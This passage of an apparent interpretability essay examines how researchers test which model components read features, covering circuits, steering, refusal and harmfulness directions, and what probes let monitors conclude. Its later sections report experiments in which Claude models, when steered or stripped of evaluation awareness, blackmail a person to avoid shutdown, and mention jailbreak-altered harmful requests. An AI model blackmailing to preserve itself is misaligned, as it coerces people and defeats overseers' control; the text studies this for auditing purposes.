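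The simplest gradient estimates were accurate for most features but too low in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream. Averaging gradients at ten points between the two activations improved the estimates. About 100 nodes explained most of Pythia-70M's performance, while the same method needed about 1,500 neurons to explain half of it. This comparison is biased towards features, because each error term in the graph can contain a lot of information. Removing the error terms from the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

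An edge in such a graph is a good reason to test a component, but a missing edge is weak evidence that the component doesn't read the feature, because the effect may fall below the threshold or pass through an error term. Marks and colleagues reduced one of the Pythia graphs to 86 nodes to make it small enough to label by hand, but the reduced graph preserved only about a fifth of the model's performance. The part they left out could include many components that read a given feature.

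For attention heads, a researcher needs separate lists of the features that affect where a head attends and those that affect what it copies. HeadVis, a tool described on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, attributes both attention and copying to features. It shows that where one head attends depends on a loose match between lines of poetry, but that the head then copies like an ordinary induction head. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) presents another way to divide attention scores among features, using small sets of directions that queries and keys share.

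### Are published circuits specific to their tasks?

Researchers could also take their candidates from circuits, the small sets of components that earlier studies identified as responsible for a task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested how specific these circuits are to a single task. They studied six tasks, including addition and science questions, in five models. For each example, they used one of two gradient-based methods to select the most important 10 per cent of components. They then built a circuit from the components selected in at least half of the examples.

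| Type of circuit | Share of an example's components that belong to the task's circuit | Is the circuit specific to its task? |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP layers | 88.6% or 78.4%, depending on the method | Hardly |
| Individual MLP neurons | 3.9% or 4.5% | Yes |

Removing a task's own circuit of heads and MLP layers lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. The circuits still mattered, since removing the same number and type of components at random usually did less damage, but they consisted largely of MLP layers that many tasks need. Circuits made of neurons were much more specific to their tasks, but shared few neurons from one example to the next.

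The two selection methods also disagreed. For the same task, their component circuits shared only 23 per cent of the components that appeared in either one. The circuits that one method selected for two different tasks shared 56 per cent. Whether a component is included in a circuit therefore depends heavily on the selection method, so it is safer to test candidates from both.

These results do not show that components read features indiscriminately. Removing an MLP layer removes everything it does, whereas testing whether the layer reads a feature means changing only that feature in its input. A layer that every task needs could still use the "Spanish" feature in only one of them.

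### Changing the input of one reader

Let r be the candidate reader, h its normal input and δ the change in the feature. The reader's immediate response is

r(h + δ) − r(h).

As in path patching, only the component being tested receives the changed input, and the researcher also measures the effect on the model's answer. For an attention head, the researcher should change the inputs to its queries, keys and values separately.

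The researcher should also replace the reader's whole input with the one from a matched run. In the language example, the question tokens are suitable for this because they are the same words after a Spanish passage and after a French one. Comparing the results of the two replacements helps distinguish an unused direction from an unused concept.

| Response when only the direction changes | Response when the whole input changes | Most likely explanation |
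|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The reader uses this direction |
| No | Yes | The reader may use another copy of the concept |
| No | No | The reader uses neither here |
| Yes | No | The patch may have opened a dormant pathway |

In the second row, the component may also be responding to some other difference between the passages, so the test needs several pairs of passages. In the third row, two effects could also be canceling each other out, and varying the size of the change might reveal this. The layer-8 MLP in GPT-2 is an example of the fourth row.

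After a researcher changes a feature's direction, a later layer may also reconstruct the original from another part of the residual stream, as the clamping experiments on Claude showed. The researcher must therefore keep applying the change at each layer up to the component being tested.

The response also needs the usual comparison with random directions of the same size. Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, show why correctly predicting the direction of an effect is not enough. They studied which number Qwen3-4B chooses when a prompt asks for one between 1 and 30. Their predictions of whether changing a particular neuron would favour 17 over 23 were correct in 34 of 36 tests. A control neuron that changed the residual stream by the same amount also matched the predicted direction in 20 of 36 tests. Its effects were about a tenth as large, so comparing effect sizes separated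 the two neurons better than counting correct predictions.

An unnaturally large change can also produce a response that never occurs in ordinary text. Huang and Liu sized their changes by how much the neuron's activation differed between prompts with different ranges of numbers. In the language example, the researcher could try changes equal to a quarter, half and all of the natural difference between Spanish and French. If the component responds only to larger changes, the test shows that it can respond to the feature, but not that it normally does.

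Normalisation, which rescales the stream before each component, can also cause a false response. Suppose the stream is (3, 4), the model rescales it to length one, and a reader has the weights (0, 1). The reader receives 4/5, or 0.8. Adding 9 units of a feature along the first coordinate changes the stream to (12, 4), and the reader's input falls by 60 per cent, to about 0.32, although the reader gives the feature no weight.

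Keeping the scale at its original value removes this effect. Adding a random vector of the same size would also reveal the effect, because this would shrink the rest of the stream by a similar amount. Makelov and colleagues note that the scale varies little between ordinary inputs, so the effect is mainly a problem for large artificial changes.

### Why a double dissociation is stronger than a null result

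A single null result does not show that a component ignores a feature. If blocking "Spanish" from a group of heads does not affect how the model continues a passage, the heads may ignore the feature. But the intervention may also have been too weak, the feature may have been absent, or the measure may have been too coarse to detect a change.

A double dissociation uses two groups of readers and two tasks. In the invented example below, task 1 is naming the language and task 2 is continuing the passage. The entries give the change in the model's preference for the correct answer, in logits.

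| Readers that no longer receive the feature | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | −2.0 | −0.1 |
| Group B | −0.1 | −1.5 |

Blocking the feature from group A clearly works, because it harms task 1. Performance on task 2 is also sensitive to losing the feature, because blocking it from group B harms that task. A weak intervention or an insensitive measure therefore cannot easily explain the two small effects.

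The interaction, which Shu also calculated for two groups of units in a vision transformer, is

(−2.0 − (−0.1)) − (−0.1 − (−1.5)) = −1.9 − 1.4 = −3.3.

The number alone is not enough, because both large effects have to be present. A table with −3.3 for group A in task 1 and zeros everywhere else would give the same number without showing that task 2 responds to the feature.

The two tasks may also use different scales, so 2.0 logits in one might not be comparable with 1.5 in the other. The pattern still holds because it only depends on comparisons within each task. Group A matters more than group B in task 1 and less in task 2.

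The table does not show whether group A fails to respond to the feature in task 2 or responds without affecting the answer. The immediate responses distinguish these cases. If group A's output changes as much in task 2 as in task 1, the group reads the feature in both tasks, and the selectivity comes from later components. The same design works with two token positions or two layers instead of two groups.

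### How small is "ignored"?

Group A's effect of −0.1 on task 2 is not zero. A researcher who wants to call the feature "ignored" should decide before the experiment how large an effect can be and still fit that label. If the limit is 0.3 logits in either direction, the label applies only if the whole confidence interval lies between −0.3 and 0.3.

| Estimated effect | 95% confidence interval | Conclusion |
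|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | −0.15 to −0.05 | Ignored within the limit |
| −0.1 | −0.7 to 0.5 | Unresolved |
| −0.8 | −1.0 to −0.6 | Not ignored |

The first effect differs reliably from zero but is too small to matter by the chosen standard. The second does not differ reliably from zero, but it could be as large as −0.7, so this result does not show that the component ignores the feature. Huang and Liu similarly classified effects of up to 0.05 nats as unresolved rather than absent.

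The limit should be small compared with the feature's effects where the model uses it. Here, 0.3 is 15 per cent of group A's effect on task 1. If random directions of the same size often have effects larger than 0.3, the experiment is too noisy for this limit. The reader's immediate response needs a separate limit because it is measured in different units.

Small effects can also add up, as they did for Gao and Gao's label readers. Tested individually against a threshold of 0.1 nats, each of those heads would have seemed unimportant. The researcher should also test candidates in groups before concluding that the model doesn't use the feature.

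### When later components change the result

A component's effect on the answer depends partly on what later components do with its output. Some normally inactive components take over when an earlier one fails, which is called self-repair. Removing a feature from one component's input may therefore leave the answer unchanged, even though the component uses the feature.

Huang and Liu found that later components can also make two similar contributions look very different. They asked Qwen3-4B to pick an integer from 1 to 30 and increased the activation of one neuron in layer 29 just before the answer. This changed the answer from 17 to 15. Both answers begin with 1, and the researchers stopped the intervention before the model processed that digit. The intervention could therefore affect the second digit only through the keys and values stored at the earlier position.

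They restored some of these stored values to their original state and recorded the outputs of the attention heads in layer 33. They then inserted either the output of head 26 or the outputs of the other 31 heads into the edited run. Both insertions pushed the model back towards 17. The table shows, in nats, how far each insertion shifted the model's preference for 7 over 5 as the second digit.

| Measurement | Head 26 | Other 31 heads |
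|---|---|---|
| Immediate contribution | 0.022 | 0.023 |
| Final effect | 0.153 | 0.034 |
| Final effect with the MLPs in layers 34 and 35 held fixed | 0.033 | 0.031 |

Head 26 and the other heads combined made almost equal immediate contributions, but head 26 had about 4.5 times the final effect. Holding the outputs of the last two MLP layers at their values from the edited run reduced the gap from 0.119 to 0.0025 nats, so most of the difference depended on how those layers responded. A researcher who measured only the final effect might have concluded that head 26 contributed far more.

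Holding only layer 34 fixed raised the effect of the 31 heads from 0.034 to 0.062, so that layer's normal response had been reducing their effect. Holding only layer 35 fixed lowered their effect to 0.010. In a second prompt, holding both layers fixed reversed the order of head 26 and the other heads.

Whether the answer changed was an even less reliable measure. When the researchers inserted stored keys and values from the edited run into the original run, the preference moved by 0.285 nats towards 5, but the answer remained 17. The reverse replacement moved the preference by 0.287 nats towards 7 and changed the answer from 15 to 17. The effects were almost equal, but only the second changed the answer because the edited run started much closer to a tie.

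Huang and Liu chose their main prompt because it was the only one of 18 in which the neuron changed the model's answer. The model was also unusually undecided between 17 and 15 on that prompt. Huang and Liu replaced whole head outputs, which may carry several features, so the experiment does not show that head 26 reads any particular one. A researcher applying their method to "Spanish" would change only that feature in each group's input, then measure the final effect both with later components free to respond and with their outputs held fixed.

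## What does a steering effect show about a direction?

Researchers name a direction either after the texts in which it is active or after what the model does when they add the direction to its activations. A direction that is strong in apologies might be called "admitting error", and one that makes the model decline requests might be called "refusal". Under selective reading, the two methods can give the same direction different names, because its effect depends on which components read it.

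If adding a direction changes a model's answer more than adding random directions of the same length does, at least one later component responds to that direction. The same component may not respond to it in ordinary text, where the direction can be weaker, occur at fewer positions or compete with other signals. Steering alone therefore doesn't establish what the direction normally does.

### Steering can reach more readers than the feature does

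Suppose a feature has a strength of 2 at one of 100 tokens and 0 at the rest. A head that attends equally to all 100 tokens receives an average of 0.02. If an experimenter adds 10 units at every token, the head receives 10 more, or 500 times its normal input. That head could account for the whole steering effect even if it never uses the feature in ordinary text. A large enough addition can also cause this problem without being spread across tokens, as with the gated neuron that a large input turned on without its usual context.

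Real experiments often add large vectors. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, added vectors up to half as long as the typical residual stream vector at every position of the model's reply. In one test, they steered models against directions associated with unsafe behaviour while giving them harmful requests altered to get past safety training. In Qwen3-8B, the average score for harmful compliance fell from 0.527 to 0.079. Random directions also lowered it, to 0.377, so about a third of the reduction may be unrelated to what the chosen directions represent. In Llama-3.1-8B, the chosen directions lowered the score from 0.340 to 0.201, while random ones lowered it only to 0.332.

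A label for a direction that is based on one kind of prompt may also be wrong for another. For example, Shu's vector for the relation between two names had opposite average effects in two forms of prompt.

### Two features for "green"

In May 2026, Anthropic published preliminary work on features that look alike but have different effects. The features came from a cross-layer transcoder, the kind of network that Palit and colleagues used to trace probe scores. Two of them, Feature A and Feature B, were active in similar texts about the colour green and directly promoted words for green. When the model read the question "What is the color of grass?", both were active at the same token. Inhibiting Feature B changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while inhibiting Feature A left it unchanged.

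Feature A connects to later features for hex codes, which programmers use to specify colours. Feature B connects to features for naming colours, including one that makes the model say "green". When Anthropic asked for the hex value of green, inhibiting Feature A changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue. An auditor who had tested Feature A only on the question about grass could have wrongly dismissed it as unused. A full double dissociation would also require that inhibiting Feature B leave the hex code unchanged.

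Anthropic ranked each feature's connections by target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA). TWERA starts from the virtual weight between two features, which measures how strongly the first affects the second through the residual stream. If the first feature writes along a direction d and the second reads along u, the virtual weight is u · d. TWERA then weights this value by statistics on how the two features activate together, so a connection with a large virtual weight ranks low if the features are rarely active together.

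For example, suppose a "green" feature has a virtual weight of 0.9 to a feature for traffic lights and 0.3 to a feature for saying "green". When the "green" feature is active, the traffic-light feature is also active 1 per cent of the time, and the feature for saying "green" 40 per cent of the time. A simplified version of the measure multiplies each weight by this share, giving 0.009 and 0.12. The second connection scores higher despite its smaller weight because the two features it connects are active together far more often.

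The adjustment matters because large weights can be useless. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026) gives an example from a one-layer transformer. To complete "ACETYLCHOLINE", the model has to predict "E" after "IN". Yet the largest virtual weight from the token "IN" to the output favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Such weights arise because many connections share a narrow residual stream. Removing the least effective 70 per cent of the virtual weights raised the model's loss by only 0.01 nats. The researchers treat TWERA as a rough substitute for measuring a weight's real effect. But it can miss suppression, because a feature that reliably switches another off will rarely be active when the other is.

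To test whether downstream connections help predict steering effects, Anthropic collected ten groups of three to five similar features. Only one feature in each group changed the answer to a particular prompt when inhibited. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group by how likely they were to be the effective one. The table gives the average rank of the correct feature on a scale where 0 is first, 1 is last, and guessing would average 0.5.

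| Information about each feature | Average rank |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Texts and the words it directly promotes | 0.446 |
| Texts and downstream features | 0.381 |
| Texts, words and downstream features | 0.355 |

The usual descriptions were only slightly better than guessing, and adding the downstream features helped modestly. In a group of five, a score of 0.355 corresponds to an average rank of about 2.4. The sample is also so small that moving the correct feature from last place to first in a single group would change the average by about 0.1, more than the gain from adding the downstream features.

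Anthropic also applied the method to features related to desperation. In the test scenario, an AI assistant can avoid shutdown by blackmailing the person responsible. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually identifies the scenario as a test and refuses. One candidate feature connected to features for acting on desperation, while the others connected to features for discussing it. Strengthening the first led the model to blackmail, but strengthening the others did not.

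Anthropic takes this as a sign that the feature causes behaviour motivated by desperation. The experiment supports the weaker claim that activating the feature strongly enough can lead to blackmail, since steering added activity that the model had not produced by itself. Testing whether the feature normally contributes to blackmail would require inhibiting it in runs where a model attempts blackmail without steering.

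### Refusal steering works mainly through what heads copy

A direction can affect where an attention head attends or what it copies, and the model's final answer does not show which. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, separated these two effects for refusal in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. Their main steering vector is the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones. Adding it at every position makes the models refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it suppresses refusal of harmful ones.

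At each new token, the researchers first ran the model without steering and stored its attention weights. They then ran it with steering, using the stored weights, so the vector could not change where any head attended. In other runs, they blocked the vector's effect on attention values or MLP layers. The table gives the share of replies that showed the intended behaviour, averaged over the three models and the two kinds of request.

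| What steering could not affect | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing blocked | 90.5% |
| Where heads attend | 81.7% |
| The values heads copy | 26.5% |
| The values, direct effect only | 43.5% |
| The MLP layers, direct effect only | 45.3% |

In the last two rows, the researchers removed the vector itself from the inputs but left the changes that earlier steered components had made. Freezing attention caused a drop of only 8.8 percentage points, compared with 64 for freezing the values. The vector therefore works mainly through what attention heads copy and through the MLP layers.

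Part of this result may come from steering every position at once. Adding the same vector to every token changes all the keys by the same amount, which shifts every attention score for a given query equally. This shift cancels in the softmax, so the attention weights stay the same. For example, scores of 1 and 3 give weights of 12 and 88 per cent, and so do scores of 3 and 5. The cancellation is only approximate in these models, because they rescale the residual stream and encode position in the keys, and the vector can still act through the queries. A refusal signal that occurs naturally at only a few tokens would not cancel in this way, so it could influence attention more than the experiment suggests.

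In the earlier multiple-choice experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a refusal feature did act through the queries of some heads. The two results don't conflict, because they come from different models, tasks and methods. But given both, it is unsafe to assume that the same components use the refusal representation in every task.

Cheng and colleagues also compared vectors found by three methods. One was the difference of averages, one was trained to make the desired replies more likely, and one was trained to favour those replies over their opposites. In Gemma and Llama, the cosines between these vectors were only 0.10 to 0.42, but the most important connections for each overlapped by about 90 per cent or more, and the connections found for one vector reproduced most of the effect of another. About a tenth of each model's connections were enough to reproduce 85 per cent of the effect, while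 random sets twice that size reproduced less than 10 per cent.

Vectors can differ this much and still have the same effect if they differ mostly in directions that don't affect the components reading them. Suppose a component has the weights (1, 0, 0). The vectors (1, 2, 0) and (1, 0, 2) have a cosine similarity of only 0.2, but adding either one changes the component's input by 1. The refusal vectors fit this description, since setting 85 to 96 per cent of a vector's entries to zero, depending on the model, preserved most of the effect.

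The components that read a steering vector also reveal meanings that are hard to find in the vector itself. When Cheng and colleagues compared one of the Gemma vectors directly with the vocabulary, they found no meaningful words. After a head in layer 16 transformed the vector, the closest words included "prohibition" and "forbidding". Another head wrote the opposite of harm-related words and worked against the steering. A single label for the vector misses this difference between the heads.

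The researchers tested only refusal, and only at one layer in each model, so they do not know whether other concepts behave the same way.

### Harmfulness and refusal have similar effects for different reasons

A model usually refuses the requests it represents as harmful, which makes harmfulness and refusal difficult to separate. To separate them, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, collected harmful requests that Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 chat models accepted and harmless requests that they refused.

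The researchers compared activations at two positions. At the last token of the user's request, activations for harmful requests that the model wrongly accepted mostly resembled those for other harmful requests, and activations for harmless requests that it wrongly refused resembled those for other harmless ones. At the last of the fixed tokens that mark the end of the user's turn, activations instead grouped by whether the model accepted or refused the request. They therefore took a harmfulness direction from the first position and a refusal direction from the second.

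Adding either direction made the models refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3, adding the harmfulness direction at its best layer made the model refuse 94 per cent of them, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse all of them. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models. Someone who relied on this test alone would have called both of them refusal directions. The average cosine between them was about 0.1 in Llama 2, but the vectors that Cheng and colleagues found show that a low cosine doesn't guarantee a different function.

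Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a task in which the two concepts should lead to opposite answers. After the request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. A stronger sense of harm should now make the model more likely to answer "Certainly". The table shows the main pattern in Qwen2.

| Request | Change | Answer before | Tendency after |
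|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Add harmfulness | No | Certainly |
| Harmless | Add refusal | No | No |
| Harmful | Subtract harmfulness | Certainly | No |
| Harmful | Subtract refusal | Certainly | Certainly |

The direction that had produced refusals now produced an affirmative answer, so it cannot only be making refusal wording more likely. A better explanation of its effect on ordinary requests is that it changes how the model judges them, and later components turn that judgment into a refusal.

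The refusal rows are less conclusive. If the refusal direction merely favours "No" over "Certainly", adding it to a harmless request and subtracting it from a harmful one would both reinforce the answer the model was already giving. Zhao and colleagues also found that subtracting it from harmless requests tended to produce "Certainly", which fits this explanation. They got similar results with other wordings. Neutral answers such as "A" and "B" would better distinguish a change of judgement from a preference for certain words.

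For many of the harmful requests that the models accepted, the activations at the end of the request were still closer to the harmful group. The models also kept this representation after the researchers trained them on 50 to 400 examples to comply with harmful requests. Their replies changed, but their harmfulness scores hardly did. This is consistent with training mostly changing how the models used the representation, although the researchers did not identify which components changed.

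Cheng and colleagues found words for both harm and refusal in the output of the heads that their steering vector affected. They built the vector by comparing harmful and harmless requests, which normally differ both in harmfulness and in whether the model refuses them. A vector built this way can carry both signals, so steering with it cannot show which one a given head uses.

### The meaning of a projection changes with depth

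The right name for a direction can also differ between layers. The October 2026 study by Scherbakov and colleagues covers 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as admitting an error and hiding it. For each side of each pair, language models wrote 1,000 stories, matched in setting, characters and genre. At each layer, the researchers subtracted the average activation for one side from the average for the other.

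To find out what a probe along such a vector measures, they tracked 3.3 million story tokens in Qwen3-8B. They identified words typical of each side of a pair and correlated each token's projection with the presence of such words at, before and after that token. The projection's correlation with the current word fell from 0.36 near the first layer to 0.075 at the output. Its correlation with preceding words levelled off around layer 12 and was 0.44 in layer 22. Its correlation with later words rose from about zero to 0.14 in layer 22 and 0.21 in layer 32.

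A high score for "admitting error" in the early layers may therefore mean that the current word is "sorry". In the middle layers, it is more likely to mean that the story so far has been about someone who admits an error. The readings there were clearest at punctuation, presumably because the model gathers information about a sentence at its end. In the late layers, the score also correlates with the words to come. Some of this correlation would arise even if the model anticipated nothing, because a coherent story keeps to its subject. None of these correlations shows that a component uses the projection.

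The effect of steering changes with depth too. When the researchers made a small addition along a concept vector at layer 10 of Qwen3-8B, the MLP layer typically cancelled about 19% of it, compared with 34% for random directions. From about the middle of the network, the MLP layers began to add to the concept's final direction instead of subtracting from it. They did so from layer 19 in Qwen, 15 in Llama and 23 in Gemma, and steering expressed the concepts most strongly at layers 19, 14 and 22, respectively. Steering much earlier may have little effect, even if the model uses the concept, because later layers remove the addition.

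Similar concepts also make a steering effect hard to name. In Qwen, the vectors for warmth and empathy have a cosine similarity of 0.943, so adding 10 units of "warmth" also raises the projection on "empathy" by 9.4. The two vectors are reliably different, but a judge reading the model's reply could reasonably describe the effect with either word. Scherbakov and colleagues therefore warn that a large projection may come from a nearby or correlated direction.

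### What monitors and auditors can conclude

A probe that fires does not show that the concept it detects governs what the model does. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that the top words in Claude Sonnet 4.5's J-lens included "leverage" and "threatening" as the model read emails that offered an opportunity for blackmail. Yet the unmodified model never attempted blackmail in 180 replies to prompts of this kind. An alarm that used these words as evidence of intent would have been wrong about all 180, although it would have correctly detected that the model had recognized the opportunity.

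The same caution applies when a projection changes gradually. Scherbakov and colleagues gave three models coding tasks they could not complete honestly, and the projection on fear rose over repeated failures in all three. The researchers did not alter that projection during the tasks, so its rise does not show that fear influenced the code. The growing number of error messages in the text could also have caused the rise. In the experiments on truth probes, ablating the features best aligned with the probe changed few answers.

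Some monitors can use a representation even when the model does not act on it. A filter for harmful requests, for example, only has to detect what the user is asking. Zhao and colleagues built such a filter from the harmfulness groups and compared it with Llama Guard 3, a model trained for this purpose. On harmful requests that had persuaded Qwen2 to comply, their filter was correct in 75 per cent of cases and Llama Guard in 17.8 per cent. On another type of disguised request, their filter was correct in 53.5 per cent and Llama Guard in 91.4 per cent. The reliability of such a representation therefore has to be measured on each kind of input.

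An ablation without effect does not show that the concept is absent, because the concept may be present in another form or matter only in another task. Ablating the "green" feature for hex codes had no effect on one question but did on another. Auditors should therefore report the task, positions, layers and measured output for each ablation. They should also report whether the same ablation had an effect in a task where the feature was known to matter.

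### Removing evaluation awareness from Sonnet 4.5

Even an ablation with a clear effect supports only some of the conclusions an auditor might want to draw. In the blackmail scenario, Sonnet 4.5 often recognised that the situation was artificial. Gurnee and colleagues tested whether this recognition contributed to its good behaviour. They selected 28 tokens that appeared high in the J-lens on six versions of the prompt, including "fake", "fictional", "scenario" and "simulation". They then ablated the J-lens vectors for these tokens at every position in the workspace layers and collected 30 replies to each version.

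The model's written reasoning described the scenario as a test in 71 per cent of replies without the ablation and 3 per cent with it. Attempts at blackmail rose with the ablation from 0 to 13 of 180, or about 7 per cent.

The increase in blackmail is good evidence that later components used at least some of the ablated directions and that this affected the model's choice. The researchers conclude that awareness of the test is one cause of the good behaviour. The replies support this interpretation. Under ablation, the model treated its shutdown as a real threat, and in a minority of cases it decided that blackmail was its only option. Awareness of the test can't be the only cause, because 167 of the 180 replies under ablation contained no attempt at blackmail, and the model usually declined on ethical grounds.

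The fall from 71 to 3 per cent is weaker evidence about awareness itself. Removing the J-lens vectors for "fake" and "fictional" could stop the model from mentioning that the scenario is a test while leaving part of that knowledge in a form that the J-lens does not capture. The model's behaviour in the 167 replies could then depend partly on the remaining awareness. This could be tested by training a new probe on the ablated activations to distinguish real situations from artificial ones, and then intervening on whatever it detects.

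The model may also use the ablated directions for other purposes. For example, it may use the directions for "scenario" and "hypothetical" to work out the consequences of an action, so ablating them could make its decisions worse even if it had never represented the situation as a test. Ablating an equal number of equally active vectors for unrelated words would help to rule out general damage, but it would not fully separate awareness of a test from reasoning about hypothetical outcomes. To separate those, the researchers would have to ablate the vectors for each group of words separately.

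The rate of 7 per cent also does not predict how often the model would attempt blackmail in a real situation that it believed in, because the ablation puts the model in a state it would not otherwise enter and all six prompts describe much the same situation. The rate of zero is uncertain too. If the replies were independent, no attempts in 180 would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.7 per cent. The intervention showed that the model can choose blackmail under these conditions, which is useful for an auditor to know, but it did not measure a hidden tendency of a fixed size.

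Since the ablation covered all positions and many layers at once, it doesn't show which parts of the model use the directions either. The model might use them directly to judge whether the threat is real, or they might first lead it to write "this is a test", which then influences later tokens. Comparing runs in which the model writes out its reasoning with runs in which it must act immediately would help to distinguish these routes.

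### When one name may be enough

If models broadcast their important concepts in a common format, much of this caution would be unnecessary in practice. Steering would still reach extra components, but they would use the direction in the same way as the components that normally read it. The amplification of J-lens vectors by Claude's weights and the successful swaps between countries both suggest that such a format exists.

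The large set of concept vectors also supports this view. Scherbakov and colleagues derived the vectors entirely from stories. For all 1,036 pairs, and in all three model families, they still found real conversations or web pages in which the vector detected its concept. Steering with the same vectors generally produced the concept expressed in the stories. So for most of these concepts, naming a vector by its inputs gives the same name as naming it by its effect on behaviour.

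But the steering prompts all concerned the theme of the concept being tested, and the researchers scored whether the reply expressed that concept, so they repeated one kind of task for many concepts. Some of the effect was also a change in vocabulary. In a test of 20 pairs on Qwen, the strongest steering raised the share of words typical of the target concept from 1.87 to 3.99 per cent. A vector could pass such steering tests and still have no influence on, for example, which tool an agent chooses.

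Gurnee and colleagues provide evidence linking what a model would say to what it does. They trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Although they never trained the behaviour itself, the model behaved better in the same situations when nobody interrupted it. After training, words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in its J-space, and ablating those representations removed most of the improvement. In this case, the directions that prepared the model to talk about its principles also influenced its actions, so an auditor could justifiably interpret them the same way in both cases. The researchers do not extend this to all behaviour, warning that a model might carry out sufficiently practised misconduct automatically, without using J-space.
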